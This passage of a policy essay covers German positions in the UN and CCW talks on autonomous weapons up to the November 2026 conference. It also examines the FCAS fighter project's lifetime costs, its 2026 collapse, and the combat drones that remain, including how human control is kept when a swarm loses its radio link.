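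Many governments considered the CCW's rules on mines too weak, even after a revision in 1996. Canada, Belgium, Germany and others therefore negotiated the Ottawa Convention against anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, and it had 164 parties in 2019. When the CCW's member states failed to agree on a sixth protocol, about cluster munitions, Norway started a separate process in 2007 that produced a treaty text by 2008. The treaty came into force in 2010, and 106 states had ratified it by 2019.

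Pletsch sees some value in the CCW and describes it as an incubator. It brings government experts together and makes the problems with a weapon better known, so more states come to favour a ban, which they can negotiate elsewhere if necessary.

The obvious objection to a ban is that the states with the most advanced weapons would not join. Dahlmann and Dickow accept that such a treaty could create a norm, but say it would initially have no effect on states that didn't join. Human Rights Watch (2019) argued that the treaties on mines and cluster munitions had been "enormously effective" without some major powers, and wanted a new treaty to stigmatise the removal of human control.

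I doubt that the comparison with mines fully holds. Mines and the injuries they cause are easy to recognise. Often only the army that used an autonomous weapon knows whether a person approved the attack, and it is hard to shame a government for something nobody can show it did. Armies also expect much more from autonomy than they got from mines, so they would be less willing to give it up.

However, a treaty without the great powers would still bind Germany. That would achieve much of what Pletsch wants, since his main complaint is about German weapons projects. Germany might also give up little militarily. Sauer argues that autonomous weapons against people are out of the question for the Bundeswehr anyway, and that it could use other autonomous weapons against military targets under human control. But he differs from Pletsch on the order of steps. He thinks Germany should first adopt rules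 for its own forces, so that it can then argue for an international agreement with more credibility.

### From the General Assembly to the November 2026 conference

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block it. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and Germany voted in favour. The Assembly only asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, but the vote showed how isolated the opponents were. In September 2024 the member states adopted the Pact for the Future, a set of commitments. Germany and Namibia led the negotiations. According to Çetin and Menninger, the first draft called urgently for a binding instrument, while the final text only urged states to continue the discussions in the existing forum.

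Germany's position had changed by then, and in May 2024 it told the secretary-general that it supported a two-tier approach, under which states would ban weapons that operate without human control and can't be used lawfully, and regulate the others. It also called the CCW the most suitable forum. Çetin and Menninger thought this offered no convincing route to a treaty. They noted that Germany had attended a large conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that April but had not endorsed its final statement. They wanted Germany to put a resolution for a binding instrument to a vote at the UN, which would have avoided the veto in Geneva.

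UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty. On 22 October 2026 Germany was one of 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to the Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Their proposal is much closer to Pletsch's 2019 demands than the Franco-German declaration was.

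The GGE had given little reason for optimism. Its September session ended with a heavily watered-down report, writes Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the CCW review conference in November is partisan but unusually detailed. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Midway through the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, as the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced. The proposal then shrank as its supporters tried to win over Russia and the United States:

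| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | All the operative parts in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
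| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference ended just before five in the morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). All 128 parties had to agree, and they accepted an instrument that might carry no legal obligations. They have until 2028 to develop it. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the outcome a "significant achievement" but admits that one could see the glass as half empty.

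I think even "half empty" is too favourable a description of the talks. In 2019 the experts were asked to clarify aspects of a framework. Seven years later, the member states have agreed to draw up an instrument whose legal status is still undecided. Pletsch judged that the need for consensus would prevent a ban in the CCW, and so far he has been right.

The criticism of Germany needs more qualification. By 2026 Germany was asking for negotiations, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Still, Germany was not among the seven countries, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland, that led the push for a treaty within a year. Løvold now concludes, as Pletsch did in 2019, that governments serious about a ban will have to pursue it outside the Geneva talks. The new mandate, however, gives Germany a reason to stay in Geneva until 2028.

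## Military AI and the cost of the FCAS fighter project

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is the main arms project behind Pletsch's suspicion about Germany's conduct in Geneva. Germany and France abandoned the fighter at its centre in June 2026. Pletsch had pointed out two years earlier that several companies were already offering drones that could operate without the fighter.

### How the system was to work

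*Future Combat Air System* (Vogel 2020), a paper for the research institute SWP, describes FCAS as a set of circles. A new crewed fighter is at the centre, surrounded by uncrewed aircraft called remote carriers, which carry sensors or weapons or are themselves munitions. A protected data network, the Air Combat Cloud, links them to the fighter, and the three together make up the Next Generation Weapon System (NGWS). An outer circle connects the NGWS to Eurofighters, French Rafale jets, tanker aircraft, ships and satellites to form the whole FCAS. The air forces were to receive the first fighters in 2040, which Vogel thought possible only if nothing went wrong.

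Vogel complained that many people said FCAS when they meant only the fighter. They overlooked the remote carriers and with them the development of armed drones that are at least partly autonomous.

Suppose a pilot sends four remote carriers towards an air defence battery. Flight control software steers them and stops them from colliding. Data fusion software merges what their sensors pick up, so the pilot sees one radar station on the screen instead of four overlapping reports of it. The critical functions begin when software searches for a target, selects the radar station, tracks it and guides a weapon into it.

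The distinction is less clear in practice, because a pilot can choose only among the objects that the software displays. *FCAS*, a position paper by the metalworkers' union IG Metall, lists AI-based decision support and data fusion among the technologies behind the data network. The union presented this as an advantage of the project, since civil aviation could use them too.

In *Vorboten des FCAS* ("Harbingers of FCAS"), Pletsch (2024) wrote that the NGWS relied on AI for flight control, data analysis and the critical functions. Pletsch cited no source for this claim, although the whole argument about autonomy depends on it. The manufacturers' statements quoted in the analysis make the claim plausible. Diehl, for example, described its remote carriers as highly automated and independent of the aircraft that launches them. But a drone that flies independently can still require a person's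 approval to attack.

### Three drones at the Berlin air show

Pletsch wrote the analysis after the ILA, Berlin's aerospace trade fair, in June 2024. Airbus had brought a full-size model of a combat drone called Wingman. The German chancellor at the time, Olaf Scholz, called it a "bridge to FCAS" in his opening speech. Two missile manufacturers, MBDA and Diehl, presented smaller remote carriers. Pletsch collected these details:

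| Drone | Size | Intended use | Timetable given in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingman (Airbus) | 15.5 m long, up to 10 tonnes | Attacks on air and ground targets, jamming of radar and radio | In service in the early 2030s |
| RCM² (MBDA) | Under 4 m long | Missiles, a warhead, sensors or jammers, with a range of over 500 km | Demonstrations in 2028, in service in the early 2030s |
| Feanix (Diehl) | Under 4 m long, under 300 kg | Interchangeable payloads, operation in swarms | Prototype around 2028 |

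The Wingman would have been only about 40 centimetres shorter than a Eurofighter, so it was more like a fighter without a cockpit than an accessory to one. Airbus hoped to sell it for a third of the price of a crewed fighter, but Pletsch noted that nobody had specified which fighter the comparison referred to.

MBDA wanted to overwhelm the enemy's defences by sending many remote carriers at once. Sending so many makes human control harder, however capable the software is. A pilot may be able to check one drone's target properly, but could hardly check a dozen in the same minute while also flying an aircraft.

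### Who has the last decision when the radio fails

Airbus promised that the pilots in the crewed aircraft would always have final authority over decisions. Gundbert Scherf, co-head of Helsing, the Munich company that was to supply AI for the Wingman, made a similar promise. He added that the most dangerous parts of an uncrewed mission require a high degree of autonomy. Pletsch replied that many questions remained open, and blamed this on the lack of international rules and of a substantive German position.

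Pletsch's second complaint is slightly unfair, because a month earlier Germany had told the UN that it favoured banning weapons that operate without human control. But its statement didn't settle whether a decision taken before launch counts as control.

Take a swarm of remote carriers on its way to attack mobile missile launchers far behind the front. The pilot in charge stays out of range. MBDA advertises its drones for places where crewed aircraft can no longer move freely, and an enemy that can keep fighters away may well have jammers too. (Airbus wanted the Wingman to jam enemy radios, so the idea was hardly new to the industry.) Halfway there, the swarm loses contact with the pilot. What it does next depends on its programming:

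- It turns back. No drone attacks without a person's approval, but the enemy has stopped the swarm with a jammer.
- It flies on and strikes the coordinates that the pilot approved earlier. A person chose the target, as with a cruise missile, but the launchers may have driven away in the meantime.
- It searches the area and attacks whatever looks like a launcher. The drones are now autonomous weapons by the usual definition, though apparently not by the one Germany had submitted in Geneva.

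A manufacturer could claim in all three cases that a human made the final decision. In the third, it would only have to say that the pilot did so by releasing the swarm. Pletsch's objection is therefore sound, because the promise means little until someone specifies what the human must decide and when.

MBDA's partial answer was that any operator in its network could in principle take over a swarm. This helps if the pilot's radio fails and another operator's still works, but not if jamming cuts off all the drones. An operator who takes over late may also not know why the pilot approved a target.

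Germany could also close the gap without an international treaty. The defence ministry could specify in a purchase contract what a drone must do when it loses contact, and the Bundestag could refuse to pay for one that keeps searching for targets. Such limits would make the drones somewhat less effective militarily, which is probably why manufacturers prefer to leave the point vague.

### From 100 billion to 2 trillion euros

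Reuters still called FCAS a 100-billion-euro project when it reported the end of the fighter (Rinke 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*), but that was roughly the estimate for development alone. In *Flug ins Ungewisse* ("Flight into the Unknown"), the December 2023 study for Greenpeace, Pletsch also included the cost of buying and maintaining the aircraft. He put the system's lifetime cost at 1.1 to 2 trillion euros up to at least the 2070s, a figure Jürgen Wagner quotes in the March 2026 issue of IMI's magazine.

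If development costs 100 billion euros, it makes up only 5 to 9% of these totals. Almost everything else is purchase and upkeep, so the total depends mainly on how many aircraft the air forces buy, what each one costs and how long they fly it. At the lower end, buying a tenth fewer aircraft would save about as much as the entire development budget, provided that the other costs fell in proportion. The highest total is 900 billion euros above the lowest, a gap nine times the development estimate.

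Pletsch's later analysis gives a reason to lean towards the lower end. In 2024 Pletsch took the companies' emphasis on cheap drones as a sign that they expected few orders for the fighter because each aircraft would be so expensive. A small fleet costs more per aircraft but less in total. But such arms projects tend to exceed their budgets. Wagner, writing for IMI, notes that in 2024 the Eurofighter with its new radar was 63 months late and about 9 billion euros over budget.

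At 2% annual inflation, prices more than double in forty years, so a total that runs into the 2070s can't be compared directly with this year's defence budget. Spread evenly over fifty years, the study's range comes to 22 to 40 billion euros a year for all the countries involved.

In the talk to SPD members three years before the study, Pletsch had put the "total volume" at 500 billion euros. The slide has no source or breakdown. The sum appears under the heading NGWS, so it may cover fewer aircraft than the study does, and it may leave out some or all of the upkeep. Comparing it with the study's figures therefore doesn't show that costs doubled or quadrupled between 2020 and 2023.

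The more important question is how much of the money Germany would save by not building FCAS. A pacifist would count all of it, but a member of parliament who wants Germany to have fighter jets would have to subtract the cost of the alternative, because American F-35s or newer Eurofighters also need decades of maintenance. The remaining savings could be far below a trillion.

Still, the study was useful to both. In 2021 the Bundestag had approved a German share of just under 4.5 billion euros, less than half a percent of Pletsch's lower total. Parliaments usually pay for such projects in instalments, and each instalment is easier to approve than the whole sum. Greenpeace also drew its own conclusion that the project would force cuts in social spending and climate protection.

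### Independence and jobs

Supporters thought that going without FCAS would be worse than paying for it. When the Bundestag was deciding on Germany's share in 2021, the conservative member of parliament Reinhard Brandl called it *the* strategic project for Europe's sovereignty in military aviation. He said it would determine whether Europeans could keep building fighters or would depend completely on the United States.

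This argument has become stronger since then. The London think tank Chatham House warns in *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) that without a European alternative to the F-35, Europe could be relying on an "increasingly unreliable" United States well into the 2040s. But it doesn't conclude that FCAS had to survive. Europe already had several competing fighter projects, and the think tank wanted governments to pool their money in one.

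IG Metall saw thousands of jobs at risk at Airbus and at suppliers. The union may be right, but jobs are a weak reason for choosing this project, since government spending on this scale would create them almost anywhere. IG Metall's own proposal, to build two aircraft with one under German leadership, was also expensive. Chatham House expected that building two would cancel much of the savings promised by cooperation. Wagner remarked that the loudest complaints about France came from those who would profit most from a German fighter.

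### The end of the joint fighter

On 8 June 2026, officials in Berlin and Paris confirmed that Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron had abandoned the joint aircraft. Two mediators had failed to save it that spring, according to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026). Both governments blamed the companies. Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, and the French manufacturer Dassault had fought for years over who would lead the project and own the technical knowledge. German media reported in 2025 that Dassault wanted 80% control of the fighter, but Dassault's head, Éric Trappier, denied this.

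The governments had also wanted different aircraft. France needed a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Merz said Germany needed neither. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, named both reasons the next day. He added that, with hindsight, Germany would organise such a project differently (Sprenger, 2026, *After FCAS demise, Germany’s options include ordering more F-35 warplanes*).

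*Prestigeprojekt stürzt ab* (Tassev, 2026), published in *junge Welt*, reported that DFG-VK welcomed the end of FCAS as long overdue. The association added, correctly, that the project had not failed for lack of money. It had not failed over killer robots either, since Wagner had ruled out ethical concerns as the reason for the looming breakdown months before the end. Pletsch's side got the result it wanted without winning its argument about cost or its argument about autonomous weapons. The Left party's parliamentary leader, Sören Pellmann, asked how much of the 4.5 billion euros the governments had wasted.

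Germany still wants a new fighter, and Pistorius plans to choose by the end of March 2027 between joining the British-Italian-Japanese programme GCAP and starting another European project, perhaps with the Swedish company Saab. He has ruled out a purely German jet, according to Linnemann (2026), in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*. The GCAP partners want their fighter in service in 2035, while a German-Swedish one would take until the early 2040s. Team Gen 6, a group of German companies, had appealed for continued funding in June because the existing FCAS contracts were due to end in 2026 (Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*).

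The data network is also due to continue. A German official told AFP that this "nervous system" linking aircraft and drones was the core of FCAS. The claim was convenient on the day the fighter project ended, and Rinke reported that keeping the name was partly a way for Macron to save face. But it also fits what Vogel wrote in 2020, that the military value would lie less in any single aircraft than in the connections between them.

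### The drones that didn't need the fighter

In 2024 Pletsch observed that manufacturers at the ILA were offering drones that could be used before the NGWS was ready and independently of it. Pletsch inferred that they were unsure whether the NGWS would survive and wanted something to sell if it didn't. Two years later the fighter project had ended, and the manufacturers were still offering the drones.

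The inference about motives is less certain. Vogel said in 2020 that the partners planned to bring parts of FCAS into use as each became ready. The air force also wanted a drone to fly beside the Eurofighter in the early 2030s. So Airbus would have had good reason to offer one even if everyone had had confidence in the fighter.

Airbus has dropped the Wingman for another drone, the U760 Ravenstorm, according to the Greek defence site OnAlert's *Η Airbus βάζει τέλος στην ανάπτυξη του Wingman* (2026). The Wingman would have been ready only around 2040, much later than Airbus had suggested in Berlin, and customers wanted something sooner. The Ravenstorm is slower, uses a business-jet engine to save money and carries over 500 kilograms. Airbus plans to have it ready for delivery by 2032, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus Unveils Ravenstorm CCA Concept In Berlin*.

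Another Airbus drone, the U740 Valkyrie, may come first. This European version of an American Kratos aircraft has already flown in Europe, and Germany wants advanced combat drones by 2029 (Newdick, *European U740 Variant Of The XQ-58A Valkyrie Has Flown*, 2026). That date looks optimistic. A week later, Germany dropped its plan to buy Boeing's MQ-28 quickly, and the wider competition will probably run into the next decade, according to TWZ's *Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat Rapid Procurement Plan* (2026).

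Helsing, which also makes one of the Bundeswehr's new loitering munitions, is building an uncrewed combat jet, the CA-1 Europa. Its AI, Centaur, beat human pilots several times in simulated air combat, and the company plans the jet's first flight for 2027, according to n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026). Flying and attacking are hard to separate in a dogfight, because much of the flying is done to get into a position to shoot. A person could still approve each shot, but if the machine wins because it reacts faster than a pilot, waiting for approval reduces its advantage.

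The end of the joint fighter does little to resolve Pletsch's concern about autonomy, and in one respect makes it more pressing. The manufacturers promise that a person in a crewed aircraft nearby will make the final decision, but Merz has publicly asked whether Germany still needs to develop a new crewed fighter. Older Eurofighters can fill that role for years, but the drones are developing faster than the next crewed fighter.

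This also gives Pletsch an opportunity. According to Wagner, France had wanted to keep Germany's long argument over armed drones from delaying FCAS. If Germany now buys drones under its own contracts, the Bundestag can set the rule for a lost radio link without first persuading France.
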